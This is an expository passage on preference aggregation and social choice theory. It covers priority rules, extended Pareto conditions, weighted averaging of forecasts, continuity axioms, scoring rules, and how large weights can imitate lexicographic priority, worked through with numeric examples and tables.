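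Velázquez-Quesada requires all members of a class to agree before they make a final decision because they have the same priority. But under this requirement, calling two experts equally reliable gives their junior a veto that the junior wouldn't have if nobody had compared the experts. That veto is hard to justify when the indifferent expert has no objection to the other's choice. Anyone who shares this concern can apply the no-objection rule to tie classes too.

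### Preference queries in databases

A similar construction is useful for searching databases. Chomicki's *Database Querying under Changing Preferences* studies *winnow*, an operation that returns every item that no other item beats. Suppose a table lists a 2002 Volkswagen, a 1997 Volkswagen and a 1997 Kia, and the user prefers newer cars within each make. Winnow returns the 2002 Volkswagen and the Kia.

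If the user isn't satisfied with the result, she can add a second preference of lower priority. Under *prioritised composition*, one item beats another if the leading preference ranks it higher, or if the leading preference ranks neither higher and the second preference ranks it higher. Unlike the priority operator, this rule treats ties and gaps in the leading preference alike, applying the second preference in both cases.

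The extra decisions can produce a cycle. Suppose the user's second preference is for cheaper cars. The 1997 Volkswagen is the cheapest, followed by the Kia and then the 2002 Volkswagen. The 2002 Volkswagen beats the 1997 one because it is newer, but the 1997 Volkswagen beats the Kia on price, and the Kia beats the 2002 Volkswagen on price. Every car loses to another, so winnow returns nothing.

When the composition is not transitive, Chomicki adds every preference that follows from a chain of others. This helps if the composition is only missing some preferences, but not if it contains a cycle, because each car in the cycle would then beat itself. The method therefore has to exclude cases where the leading preference puts one item above another, but a chain of lower-priority preferences puts the second above the first through pairs that the leading preference does not rank.

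The priority operator never produces such a cycle. It leaves the Kia unranked against both Volkswagens, because the leading preference doesn't compare different makes. Winnow returns the Kia and the 2002 Volkswagen, as before. But the user's preference for cheaper cars has no effect except between cars of the same make and year. She can't fix this by declaring cars of different makes equally good, because the Kia would then tie with both Volkswagens even though one Volkswagen beats the other. She has to compare the makes directly or put price first.

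## What must a merged group do when its two parts agree?

Arrow's framework considers how a fixed group's rankings might vary. We can also keep each member's ranking fixed and ask what happens when two groups merge. Suppose two panels of three judges score the same two entries, x and y, and each panel ranks them by median score. The panels then merge, and no judge changes a score.

| Panel | Scores for x | Scores for y | Medians | Preference |
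|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 6, 7 | 5, 5, 5 | 6 and 5 | x |
| Second | 1, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 9 | 3 and 2 | x |
| Merged | 1, 1, 3, 3, 6, 7 | 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 9 | 3 and 5 | y |

Both panels prefer x, but the merged panel prefers y.

*Extended weak Pareto* rules out such reversals by requiring that if two groups with no members in common each find x at least as good as y, their union does too. *Strict extended Pareto* also requires the union to strictly prefer x in that case if either group does. Ranking by median score violates both conditions.

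Extended Pareto comes from the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik. Bajgiran and Owhadi cite a 1982 book chapter by the pair, while Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, trace it to a 1974 text. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, points out that most voting rules combine preferences within smaller units and then combine the units' results. Extended Pareto requires the final result to respect any agreement among the units.

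If a group of one adopts its member's ranking, the extended Pareto conditions imply the ordinary ones. The proof builds a group by adding one member at a time. If every member finds x at least as good as y, so does the group at each step, which gives Pareto for weak preference. Under the strict version, if some members also strictly prefer x, the group's preference becomes strict when the first of them joins and stays strict, which gives strong Pareto.

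The reverse doesn't hold, because the ordinary conditions apply to each group separately. Suppose P, Q and R use the lexicographic rule, but P has priority over Q when the two are alone, and the priority order is Q, P, R when all three are together. Every group satisfies strong Pareto. If P and R prefer x to y and Q prefers y to x, then P and Q as a pair prefer x, and so does R, but the three together prefer y.

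### How the two priority rules handle a merger

The top-rank-only rule with a strict priority order satisfies extended weak Pareto. The merged group's highest-ranked member is also the highest-ranked member of one of its parts, so the merged group adopts that part's ranking. Therefore, if both parts rank x at least as high as y, the merged group does too.

The rule fails the strict version because that version implies strong Pareto, which the rule violates when P ties a and b but Q prefers b.

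The lexicographic rule with a strict priority order satisfies both versions. Suppose two disjoint groups each find x at least as good as y. If every member is indifferent, both groups and the union tie the two options. Otherwise, the highest-ranked member of the union who isn't indifferent decides the union's preference, and also decides the preference of his or her own group. Since that group finds x at least as good as y, this member must prefer x, so the union strictly prefers x.

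If we add IIA, strict extended Pareto forces the inputs into a strict priority order. Suppose a rule satisfies both conditions and produces a weak order of at least three options for every finite group and every profile. Each group satisfies strong Pareto, so by repeated use of Arrow's theorem it follows a lexicographic rule with a strict priority order. The orders of different groups must also match. Suppose P came before Q when the two were alone but after Q in some larger group. Let P prefer x to y, let Q prefer y to x, and let everyone else in the larger group be indifferent. P and Q together prefer x and the others are indifferent, so strict extended Pareto requires the larger group to prefer x. But Q outranks P in that group, so the group prefers y, a contradiction.

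Without IIA, strict extended Pareto can instead rule out any priority among the inputs. It usually does so when every group must have its own forecast or utility function.

### Why agreement leads to averaging

Bajgiran and Owhadi consider inputs whose outputs are lists of numbers, such as forecasts, so that each output is a point in space. A rule f gives every finite group A an output f(A). It satisfies *weighted averaging* if, whenever A and B are disjoint,

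f(A ∪ B) = λf(A) + (1 − λ)f(B)

for some number λ from 0 to 1. The union's output then lies on the straight line segment between the outputs of its parts. The value of λ may change from one merger to the next. *Strict* weighted averaging excludes 0 and 1, so that neither part can override the other completely.

A preference is *linear* if it uses a list of numbers as weights and ranks options by the weighted sum. For instance, a forecast's probabilities for dry weather, rain and snow can be used as weights to rank bets on the weather by their expected payout. Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that, for linear preferences, weighted averaging is equivalent to extended weak Pareto, and strict weighted averaging is equivalent to strict extended Pareto.

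The easy direction is that if two groups both expect bet x to pay at least as much as bet y, then so does anyone whose forecast is an average of theirs.

For the other direction, suppose one group's forecast is 50% dry, 50% rain and no snow, and another's is 20% dry, 20% rain and 60% snow. The merged group settles on 40% dry, 25% rain and 35% snow. Each figure lies between the two original ones, but the new forecast isn't on the segment between the old forecasts, because dry weather and rain are equally likely everywhere on that segment. Both original groups are indifferent between not betting and a bet that wins $1 if it rains and loses $1 if it stays dry. The merged group expects to lose 15 cents on that bet, which violates extended weak Pareto. Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that some pair of options reveals a violation whenever the merged group's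 forecast lies off the segment.

The theorem also assumes that all the inputs agree on at least one strict comparison, which puts their outputs on a common scale. When the inputs are forecasts, this assumption always holds, because everyone prefers a certain dollar to nothing.

The same reasoning applies to tastes. In the standard theory of expected utility, a person assigns a utility to each prize and ranks lotteries by their average utility. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, give this example:

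| | $0 | $200 | $500 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1 |

The two people agree that $500 has a joint utility of 0.55. This is a fifth of the way from person 1's utility of 0.50 to person 2's utility of 0.75, so person 1 has a weight of 0.8 and person 2 a weight of 0.2. The joint utility of $200 must then be 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24.

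Suppose they set the joint utility of $200 at 0.32 instead. A 60% chance of $500 is worth 0.30 to person 1 and 0.45 to person 2. A 75% chance of $200 combined with a 12% chance of $1,000 is worth 0.27 and 0.42, so both people prefer the first gamble. But the joint utilities are 0.33 and 0.36, so as a pair they prefer the second. So if the pair must prefer whatever both people prefer, their compromise on the utility of one amount determines the utility of every other.

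### Ranks and weights

Because weighted averaging allows λ to be 0 or 1, one group can override another, and this makes room for a priority order. Bajgiran and Owhadi's main theorem states that, if the outputs are varied enough, every rule that satisfies weighted averaging consists of a weak order over the inputs and a positive weight for each input. The output of a group is the weighted average of the outputs of its highest-ranked members:

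f(A) = Σ w(x)f(x) / Σ w(x),

where both sums run over the members of A that share the highest rank in A. The weights don't depend on the group. They are comparable only within a tie class, since doubling all the weights in one class changes nothing.

For example, suppose experts 1, 2 and 3 share the top rank, with weights 1, 1 and 2, and expert 4 ranks below them.

| Experts present | Dry | Rain | Snow |
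|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 1 and 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 and 3 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 and 3 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| All four | 35% | 35% | 30% |

With all three top experts present, the chance of rain is (20 + 80 + 2 × 20)/4 = 35%. Expert 4's forecast matters only if the other three are all absent, however confident expert 4 is about snow. When the tied experts disagree, the rule takes a weighted average of their forecasts, whereas tied inputs in Arrow's framework block each other.

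*Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) applies the theorem to statistical models. A model is *admissible* if no other model has an expected error at least as low in every possible state of the world and lower in at least one. Averaging the estimates of admissible models can produce an inadmissible model. But under fairly general conditions, every admissible model is the best response to some *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible states. The paper therefore averages the priors of the highest-ranked experts, then looks for the best response to the average.

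Bajgiran and Owhadi show that if a rule satisfies strict weighted averaging and its outputs don't all lie on one line, there is only one tie class, so every member has a positive weight in every group. The table violates the strict condition because of expert 4. As a group, experts 1, 2 and 3 are indifferent to a bet that costs 30 cents and pays $1 if it snows, while expert 4 strictly wants it. Strict extended Pareto therefore requires the group of all four to want the bet. But their joint forecast still gives snow a 30% chance, so the group is indifferent.

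The theorem applies only if the merged group has a forecast of its own, so it is consistent with the earlier result that the lexicographic rule satisfies strict extended Pareto. If expert 4 breaks the ties of the other three under that rule, the four want the bet at 30 cents and refuse it at any higher price. No forecast leads to this behaviour, because anyone who strictly wants the bet at 30 cents must think the chance of snow is above 30%, and would then also accept a slightly higher price.

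### Why the weights don't depend on the group

The table also shows how the proof works. Suppose we know the top three experts' individual forecasts and the joint forecasts of experts 1 and 2 and of experts 1 and 3. The joint forecast of all three must lie on the segment from the forecast of experts 1 and 2 to that of expert 3, and also on the segment from the forecast of experts 1 and 3 to that of expert 2. These segments cross only at 35% dry, 35% rain and 30% snow.

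This point determines the combined forecast of experts 2 and 3, which must lie both on the segment between their own forecasts and on the line from expert 1's forecast through the crossing point. The only such forecast is 20% dry, 40% rain and 40% snow. The ratios between the experts' weights must therefore multiply. If expert 3 counts twice as much as expert 1, and expert 1 as much as expert 2, then expert 3 must count twice as much as expert 2. Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, call this a "no arbitrage" condition, and Baucells and Sarin compare it to exchange rates between currencies.

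For larger groups, the proof removes one member at a time. The output of A lies on the line through the output of any one member and the output of the rest. If the members' outputs aren't all on one line, two such lines cross at a single point, which is the output of A. If they are all on one line, the proof adds an outsider whose output is off the line, finds the output of the enlarged group, and uses it to find the output of A.

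Finding the priority order takes one more step. Say that y overrides x if the output of the pair is y's. Suppose z overrides x, but y doesn't override x and z doesn't override y. A weak order can't allow this, since x would rank at least as high as y, y at least as high as z, and z above x. If the three outputs don't lie on one line, we can rule it out by merging the three inputs in different ways:

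- Merging {x, z} with y puts the joint output on the segment between the outputs of z and y.
- Merging {x, y} with z puts it on the segment between z's output and a point other than y's output. This segment meets the previous one only at z's output, so the joint output must be z's.
- Merging {y, z} with x puts it on the segment between x's output and a point other than z's output. This segment doesn't contain z's output, which is a contradiction.

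Baucells and Sarin use the geometry to save work in group decisions. They assume any two people can agree on a joint utility for at least one outcome. A group of ten has 45 pairs but needs only nine such agreements, provided they link everyone. Suppose an outcome has a utility of 0.25 for person 1, 0.45 for person 2 and 0.35 for person 3. If persons 1 and 2 settle on 0.35, and persons 1 and 3 settle on 0.30, each agreement is halfway between their utilities, so all three people have equal weights. In practice, they advise each pair to seek compromises on further outcomes, and to revisit the first one if the ranking it implies looks wrong to either person.

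So far every group has had a complete ranking. Baucells and Samet allow groups, but not individuals, to leave pairs unranked. They assume strict extended Pareto, and that for each person there are two prospects between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. They show that if two overlapping groups have complete rankings, so does their union, because a shared member links the two groups' scales. This can fail without the assumption about individual prospects. In their four-person example, the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4} have complete rankings, but the whole group doesn't.

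### When all the outputs lie on one line

The proof depends on lines that cross, so it fails if all the outputs lie on one line. This happens whenever the inputs give a single number, such as the chance of rain. Bajgiran and Owhadi give an example in which strict weighted averaging holds but no fixed weights fit. In terms of rain, it has three forecasters:

| Forecasters | Chance of rain |
|---|---|
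| x | 0% |
| y | 50% |
| z | 100% |
| x and y | 25% |
| y and z | 75% |
| x and z | 37.5% |
| x, y and z | 43.75% |

Each joint forecast lies strictly between the forecasts of the parts, however one divides the group. The first two pairs imply that x and y have equal weights and that y and z do too, so the joint forecast of x and z should be 50%. It is actually 37.5%, which requires x to have 5/3 the weight of z.

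When forecasts lie on a line, even a priority order may not exist. Suppose the individual forecasts and those of the first two pairs stay the same, but x and z together forecast 100%, and all three together forecast 60%. Each merged group's forecast is still a weighted average of its parts' forecasts. But z overrides x while y compromises with both, and no weak order can rank z above x and tie y with both.

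Some common methods also satisfy extended Pareto only when opinions lie on a line, as they do on a yes-or-no question. For example, averaging the logarithms of the odds in two forecasts satisfies strict weighted averaging on such a question, because a higher probability always means higher log-odds. The natural extension to three outcomes takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one forecaster gives dry weather, rain and snow probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives 10%, 80% and 10%. Both put snow at 10%, but the merged probability is about 15%, so the merged group would pay more for a bet on snow than either forecaster would.

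### The missing case of a strict order

In the version with ranks, fixed weights aren't guaranteed even when the outputs don't all lie on one line. If the three rain forecasters from the first example rank above a fourth input whose output is off their line, the rule still satisfies weighted averaging and still has no fixed weights, because the fourth input never affects the other three.

Bajgiran and Owhadi therefore assume *strong richness*. Each input must tie in priority with two others such that the three outputs aren't on one line. Every tie class must then contain at least three inputs. In the weather example, expert 4 ties with no other expert, so the table doesn't meet this assumption, although it has the form the theorem describes.

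Strong richness also excludes every strict priority order, because in such an order each input either overrides or gives way to every other. Bajgiran and Owhadi correctly list strict orders as a special case of their general form, since such rules satisfy weighted averaging. But the theorem doesn't show that a rule under which one part always prevails must rank its inputs.

A short argument fills this gap. Suppose the inputs' outputs are all different, and the union of two disjoint groups always adopts the output of one of them. For any two inputs, exactly one then overrides the other. Suppose x overrides y, y overrides z, and z overrides x. We can form the group of all three in three ways:

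| Merger | Output of the pair | Possible outputs of all three |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y} with z | x's | x's or z's |
| {y, z} with x | y's | y's or x's |
| {z, x} with y | z's | z's or y's |

No output appears in all three rows, so such a cycle is impossible. Since in every pair of inputs one overrides the other, the inputs form a strict priority order.

It remains to show that larger groups adopt the output of their highest-ranked member, *t*. Suppose this holds for all smaller groups, and choose two other members, *a* and *b*. Splitting off *a* shows that the group's output is either *t*'s or *a*'s, and splitting off *b* shows that it is either *t*'s or *b*'s. Since *a* and *b* have different outputs, the group's output must be *t*'s. The argument uses no geometry, so it also covers yes-or-no forecasts and outputs that aren't numbers, such as diagnoses or rankings.

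### Does the rank belong to the input or to its opinion?

These theorems start from one fixed list of outputs, so the priority order they produce may depend on the particular opinions being combined. Suppose a cautious planner always adopts the highest forecast of rain in the group. When two groups merge, the higher of their two forecasts prevails, so the rule satisfies weighted averaging. If the forecasts are 10%, 40% and 70%, the rule gives a strict priority order with the 70% forecaster at the top. If the forecasters swap forecasts, they also swap ranks. A hierarchy of senior and junior advisers, by contrast, does not change with their opinions.

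We have to compare different profiles to tell whether a person's weight depends on who they are or on what they prefer. Bajgiran and Owhadi do this for strict extended Pareto. They assume that there are at least four people, that their preferences over lotteries are varied enough, and that everyone prefers one particular lottery to another. They find that each person's weight can depend on that person's own preferences but not on anyone else's.

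The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if individuals and society both follow expected utility theory, a Pareto condition makes society's utility a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Extended Pareto adds that the same weights apply in every subgroup. Dhillon adds anonymity and a weakened form of IIA, and arrives at *relative utilitarianism*, which scales each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then sums them. Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo later found a counterexample to Dhillon's theorem. Bajgiran and Owhadi repair the theorem by requiring everyone to agree about one pair of lotteries.

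### Menus and events of probability zero

The inputs can also be options on a menu. Suppose each meal has a price and a calorie count, and the output for a menu is the average price and calories of the meals a diner chooses from it over many visits. Under strong richness, Bajgiran and Owhadi show that weighted averaging holds exactly when the diner follows a *two-stage Luce rule*, which Federico Echenique and Kota Saito introduced. The diner considers only the highest-ranked meals on the menu and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The ranks and relative weights can be worked out from the averages, without a record of individual choices. Under a strict priority order, no two meals share a rank, so the diner always chooses the highest-ranked meal on the menu.

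Learning from evidence has the same structure. Let the inputs be events that can't happen together, and let f(A) be a forecaster's belief after learning that one of the events in A has happened. Suppose the wind is westerly with probability 1/4, southerly with probability 1/4 and northerly with probability 1/2, and the forecasts for the three directions are those of experts 1, 2 and 3. If the forecaster learns that the wind is westerly or southerly, Bayes' rule averages the forecasts for those two directions, weighting each by the probability of its event. The result is 50% dry and 50% rain, as in the table.

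Now suppose the forecaster gives an easterly wind a probability of zero, and the wind turns out to be easterly. Bayes' rule gives no answer because it would require dividing by zero, but a priority order does. Easterly wind ranks below the other directions, so it has no effect while any of them is possible. Once it is the only possibility left, the forecaster adopts the forecast for easterly wind, which is expert 4's. Bajgiran and Owhadi show that, under strong richness, weighted averaging holds exactly when beliefs come from a *conditional probability system*. Such a system specifies beliefs for every event, including those of probability zero, and keeps them consistent with Bayes' rule. The weights within a lower tie class are then the relative probabilities of its events once the evidence has ruled out all higher-ranked events.

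## Why does continuity exclude strict priority, and can weights imitate it?

If the other three weather experts are indifferent to a bet on snow at 30 cents and expert 4 only breaks their ties, the four as a group want the bet at 30 cents but refuse it at 30.01 cents, even though expert 4 thinks it is worth 90 cents. Priority rules produce such jumps whenever the top input compares options on a continuous scale. A *continuity* condition requires small changes to have small effects. It can apply to changes in the options, the inputs or the amount of evidence, and which rules it excludes depends on this choice.

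### A preference without a utility function

A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Suppose a buyer compares flats by quietness first and size second, and each quality can take any value from 0 to 1. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function represents a lexicographic preference like this one.

Suppose there were such a function u. At each level of quietness q, the largest flat is better than the smallest, so u(q, 0) is less than u(q, 1), and we can pick a fraction r(q) strictly between them. If q′ is quieter than q, the smallest flat at q′ still beats the largest flat at q. Therefore

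r(q) < u(q, 1) < u(q′, 0) < r(q′),

and different levels of quietness have different fractions. But we can number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, whereas Georg Cantor proved that no such list contains every real number between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions to go round, so u can't exist.

The proof needs a continuous scale only for the quantity that comes first. If quietness came in grades from 0 to 9, the grade plus half the size would represent the preference, because a difference of one grade would outweigh any difference in size.

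### Breaking a tie means outweighing someone

Suppose a senior input H and a junior input L form a group, and all three rank lotteries by expected utility. H ranks x and y equally and L prefers x, so strict extended Pareto requires the group to prefer x. Now replace x with a lottery that has a tiny probability of giving z, a prize H ranks below y, and otherwise gives x. If that probability is small enough, the group's expected utility barely changes and it still prefers the lottery to y. But H now strictly prefers y. So if L can break H's ties, L must sometimes override H's strict preferences too.

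In the weather example, a joint forecast of 31% for snow would break the tie. But the group would then also buy the bet for 30.5 cents, even though the top three experts expect to lose half a cent on it.

A group with a linear utility must therefore either ignore L, which strict extended Pareto forbids, or sometimes let L outweigh H, in which case H does not have strict priority. The lexicographic rule avoids this choice because it gives the group a preference that no linear utility represents.

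That preference violates the continuity axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Bajgiran and Owhadi also assume in their account of conditional preferences. The axiom requires that if x is better than y and y is better than z, some lottery between x and z is at least as good as y. Under the lexicographic rule, x is better than y because L breaks the tie, and y is better than z because H prefers it. But any chance of z, however small, makes the lottery worse than y, because H then strictly prefers y and overrides L.

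In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that if expected utility theory drops the continuity axiom and there are finitely many prizes, a person's preferences can be represented by a list of linear utilities instead of one. The person compares lotteries by the first utility, then by the second if the first is tied, and so on. If groups may also have such lists, the lexicographic rule is allowed again.

### Do similar inputs share a rank?

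Continuity can also apply to the inputs. Suppose we describe each forecaster by a few measurements, such as years of experience and distance from the nearest weather station. Bajgiran and Owhadi call an aggregation rule continuous if, when we replace a group member, the group's output approaches the original output as the replacement becomes more similar to that member.

Their Theorem 3 adds weighted averaging and strong richness as assumptions. It follows that all inputs sufficiently similar to x have the same rank as x, and that weights vary continuously.

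To see why, let y be an input that ties with x in rank but has a different output. Strong richness guarantees that such an input exists. The output of the pair lies strictly between the outputs of x and y. If we replace x with a close enough input x′, continuity requires the pair's output to stay near that intermediate point. But if x′ outranked y, the pair's output would be close to x's, and if y outranked x′, it would be y's. So x′ must tie with y, and therefore with x.

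By Theorem 4, if the inputs form a convex set (one that contains the whole segment between any two of its members), they all have the same rank. Under strong richness, this follows from Theorem 3. Each point on the segment between two inputs has the same rank as nearby points on it, so the rank is constant along the segment.

Bajgiran and Owhadi state Theorem 4 under a weaker assumption, that the outputs don't all lie on one line, and this is not enough. Suppose there is one forecaster at each level of seniority s from 0 to 1. The forecaster at level s gives rain a probability of s/2 and snow a probability of s²/2, and each group adopts the forecast of its most senior member. The outputs lie on a curve, and the rule satisfies weighted averaging even though no two forecasters share a rank. The rule is also continuous, because replacing a forecaster with one of similar seniority barely changes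 the group's forecast.

A strict priority order can therefore be continuous if the inputs differ in only one respect. It can't be continuous if they vary freely in two or more respects and all have different outputs. By the reasoning behind Theorem 3, an input that outranks y still outranks y after a small change, and an input below y stays below. When inputs vary in two or more respects, we can move between any two of them without passing through y, so y must be above all the others or below them all. This can't be true of every input, because only one can be at the top and one at the bottom.

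The same problem arises for rules that choose from menus. Bajgiran and Owhadi cite a 1980 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Nimrod Megiddo that no continuous choice rule satisfies Plott's path independence, and they extend it to rules that satisfy only weighted averaging.

### Evidence that can repeat

A third kind of continuity concerns how much evidence it takes to change a ranking. *Inductive Inference* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 2003) considers a predictor who ranks possible outcomes given any database of past cases, which may contain the same case many times. Its *combination axiom* is strict extended Pareto applied to databases. Its *Archimedean axiom* requires that if a ranks above b given database I, then a also ranks above b given any other database J with enough copies of I added. Gilboa and Schmeidler's book *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* explains this as meaning that no body of evidence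 is infinitely weightier than another.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also assume that every database gives a weak order and that, for any strict order of any four options, some database ranks them in that order. The four axioms imply that each case c supports each option a by some amount w(a, c), and that the predictor ranks options by their total support.

For any two options a and b, the other axioms give each case a number, positive if it tends to favour a, such that no database favouring a has a negative total and no database favouring b has a positive one. The proof uses the Archimedean axiom to show that a total of zero always means a tie. Suppose a database I with a total of zero strictly favours a, and J has a negative total. Then J plus any number of copies of I has the same negative total as J, so it can't favour a. But the Archimedean axiom requires it to favour a once there are enough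 copies, which is a contradiction. Without the axiom, a second set of numbers could decide between a and b when the total is zero, and the rule could be lexicographic again.

The diversity condition on four options is easier to relax. O'Callaghan (2019), in *Second-order Inductive Inference*, requires only that the databases give at least three of the six strict rankings of any three options. To compensate, he adds a condition on how the predictor's rankings extend to new kinds of cases. He still keeps the Archimedean axiom.

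*A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* illustrates a violation of continuity with a physician who operates if and only if surgery succeeded for the most similar past patient. A success for that patient then outweighs any number of failures for less similar ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler think the example counts more against the physician's method than against the axiom. They add that one could drop the axiom and restate the theorem in nonstandard analysis, which allows infinitely small and infinitely large numbers.

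I find the axiom less compelling when evidence can refute a theory outright. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out in *Simplicity and likelihood* (2010) that if theories are probability distributions over independent observations, the axiom holds as long as no observation can completely refute a theory. One black swan disproves the theory that all swans are white, however many white swans we then see. Refutations therefore rightly have strict priority over other evidence.

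The Archimedean axiom can also be applied to some comparisons and not others. In *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026) consider a planner who ranks populations by how many people are in each position, such as being well fed or having access to art classes. Two positions are comparable if enough people in either one are at least as good as a single person in the other. If the axiom applies only among comparable positions, the planner sorts positions into classes, adds up utilities within each class, and compares the totals lexicographically, starting with the most basic class. If it applies to all positions, the planner compares populations by a single total.

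### Scoring rules that break ties

Voting theory has a close parallel in which scoring rules, rather than voters, are ranked by priority. A *scoring rule* assigns a fixed number of points to each place in a voter's ranking and adds up the points each option receives. Plurality voting and the Borda count are examples.

H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that scoring rules follow from three conditions on how electorates of any size choose winners. The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and be *consistent*, meaning that if two separate electorates have any winners in common, the combined electorate elects exactly those. These conditions allow a second scoring rule to break the ties of the first, a third to break the ties of the second, and so on. Young's continuity condition, the counterpart of the Archimedean axiom, requires that if option *a* wins alone in one electorate,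 adding enough copies of that electorate to any other makes *a* win alone. Adding this condition leaves only single scoring rules.

John Smith published similar results for full rankings in 1973. *The Axiomatic Characterization of Majority Voting and Scoring Rules* presents Young's 1974 version for rankings, partly because it can be compared directly with the theorem on dictatorship.

Continuity excludes rules such as plurality with ties broken by the Borda count. Suppose one voter ranks the options a, c, b and another ranks them b, a, c. Options a and b have one first place each, and a wins on Borda points by 5 to 4. If a third voter ranks the options b, a, c, then b wins by two first places to one. Adding a million more copies of the first two voters doesn't change this, because each copy gives a and b one more first place each. Option b stays ahead by one first place, although a now leads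 by a million Borda points.

### When weights reproduce priority exactly

People often use large weights in place of priority, because a weighted sum is easy to compute. Suppose three inputs score each option with a whole number from 0 to 9. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 reproduce the lexicographic rule, because the weighted sum is the three scores written as one number. Scores of 5, 0 and 2 give 502, and scores of 4, 9 and 9 give 499, so the first option ranks higher.

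In general, let gᵢ be the smallest difference between two scores that input i can give, and Rᵢ the largest. If every combination of scores can occur, positive weights reproduce the priority order 1, 2, …, n exactly when, for every input i except the last,

wᵢgᵢ > wᵢ₊₁Rᵢ₊₁ + … + wₙRₙ.

A weighted sum imitates strict priority when the smallest weighted lead that each input can give an option is greater than the largest weighted lead that all the lower inputs together can give its rival. For whole-number scores from 0 to m, the smallest whole-number weights that work are 1 for the last input, m + 1 for the one above it, (m + 1)² for the next, and so on. With three inputs scored from 0 to 9, the weights are 100, 10 and 1. A top weight of 99 would be too small, because scores of 1, 0, 0 would tie with scores of 0, 9, 9.

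The weight an input needs depends on the scales of the inputs ranked below it, not on its own scale. Suppose a hotel guide ranks hotels first by a rating of one to five stars, then by a cleanliness score in whole points from 0 to 100, and last by whether they have a lift. Weights of 202, 2 and 1 are enough to preserve this priority. For the Olympic medal table, if no country can win more than 400 medals of any one colour, a gold can count 160,801 points, a silver 401 and a bronze 1.

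Weights can even turn the Borda count into a serial dictatorship. Each adviser gives an option one point for every option ranked no higher, including itself. With three options, these scores range from 1 to 3, so weights of 9, 3 and 1 are enough. In the original profile, P ties a and b above c, so P gives a and b 3 points each and c 1 point. The weighted totals are 27 + 9 + 1 = 37 for b, 27 + 3 + 2 = 32 for a and 9 + 6 + 3 = 18 for c, which gives the lexicographic outcome. With these weights, the Borda count satisfies IIA, but P is a dictator.

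Weighting fails to reproduce strict priority if any input other than the lowest-priority one has continuous scores. Suppose two inputs can each give any score from 0 to 1, and the first has a weight of 1,000 and the second a weight of 1. Option x scores 0.5005 and 0, and option y scores 0.5 and 1. Strict priority puts x first, but the weighted sums are 500.5 for x and 501 for y. If the first weight is M, the same failure occurs whenever x's first score is higher by less than 1/M and y's second score is higher by 1, so a larger weight only makes the failing gap smaller.

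By Debreu's argument, no other formula that gives each option a single number works either. If the first score can be any fraction between 0 and 1 but no other number, his argument doesn't apply and a utility function exists. To construct one, we number the fractions, reserve an interval of length 1/2ᵏ for the k-th, place the intervals in the order of the fractions, and use the second score to choose a point within each interval. Fixed weights still fail, because two fractions can be as close together as we like.

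For a finite list of known options, suitable weights always exist because the smallest gap is positive. Those weights can fail if a new option creates a smaller gap or if more people vote. In the plurality example, option b leads by one first place. If a first place counts as 1,000 Borda points, b wins with 1,000 copies of the original pair but loses with 1,002. With three options and at most N voters, a weight of 2N + 1 on first places is enough.

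Weights can also approximate priority for recent signals. Bajgiran and Owhadi show that if a forecaster's beliefs satisfy strict weighted averaging, are varied enough and don't change when all the evidence ages equally, then a signal's weight shrinks or grows by a constant factor q with each period of age. If q is 0.01, the latest signal dominates older ones of similar intrinsic weight, but a hundred of them from the previous period together count as much as it does. Full priority for the latest signal would require q = 0, which strict weighted averaging excludes.

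### Trivial differences at the top

A common objection to priority is that a trivial difference at the top outweighs any difference below. Rusonik and colleagues make this point about leximin, under which no amount of food for millions of others would justify cutting the poorest person's rice from 400 to 390 grams a day. Their own rule allows trade-offs within a class, so it can weigh one person's food against another's, but the objection still applies between classes. If nutrition ranks above art lessons, the smallest nutritional loss to one person outweighs art lessons for everybody.

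Continuous scores also create a practical problem because exact ties almost never occur. If a doctor compares treatments by estimated survival and uses cost only to break ties, cost will hardly ever matter, and an estimation error of a hundredth of a percentage point can determine the choice.

One reply is to ignore small differences. Suppose the doctor treats survival rates less than five percentage points apart as tied, and then chooses the cheaper treatment:

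| Treatment | Survival | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| a | 78% | $30,000 |
| b | 74% | $20,000 |
| c | 70% | $10,000 |

Treatment b beats a on cost, and c beats b on cost, but a beats c on survival, so the preferences form a cycle. The psychologist Amos Tversky called rules of this kind lexicographic semiorders, and showed in 1969 that some people's choices follow these rules and form cycles. This happens because closeness isn't transitive. If differences below five points always counted as ties and ties were transitive, then 0% would tie with 4%, 4% with 8%, and so on, so 0% would tie with 100% and survival would never matter.

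Coarse scores avoid the cycle. If the doctor sorts survival rates into bands of ten points, all three treatments fall in the band from 70% to 79%, so they are ranked by cost, in the order c, b, a. Each treatment has a fixed band, so the ranking is always transitive, and weights can imitate it because there are only finitely many bands. However, a trivial difference can still decide the ranking at the edge of a band. A treatment with 80% survival ranks above one with 79.9%, however much more expensive it is, while a nine-point difference within a band matters only if the costs are equal. Rusonik and colleagues allow a similar device, in which the first utility records only whether a person has enough of some resource.

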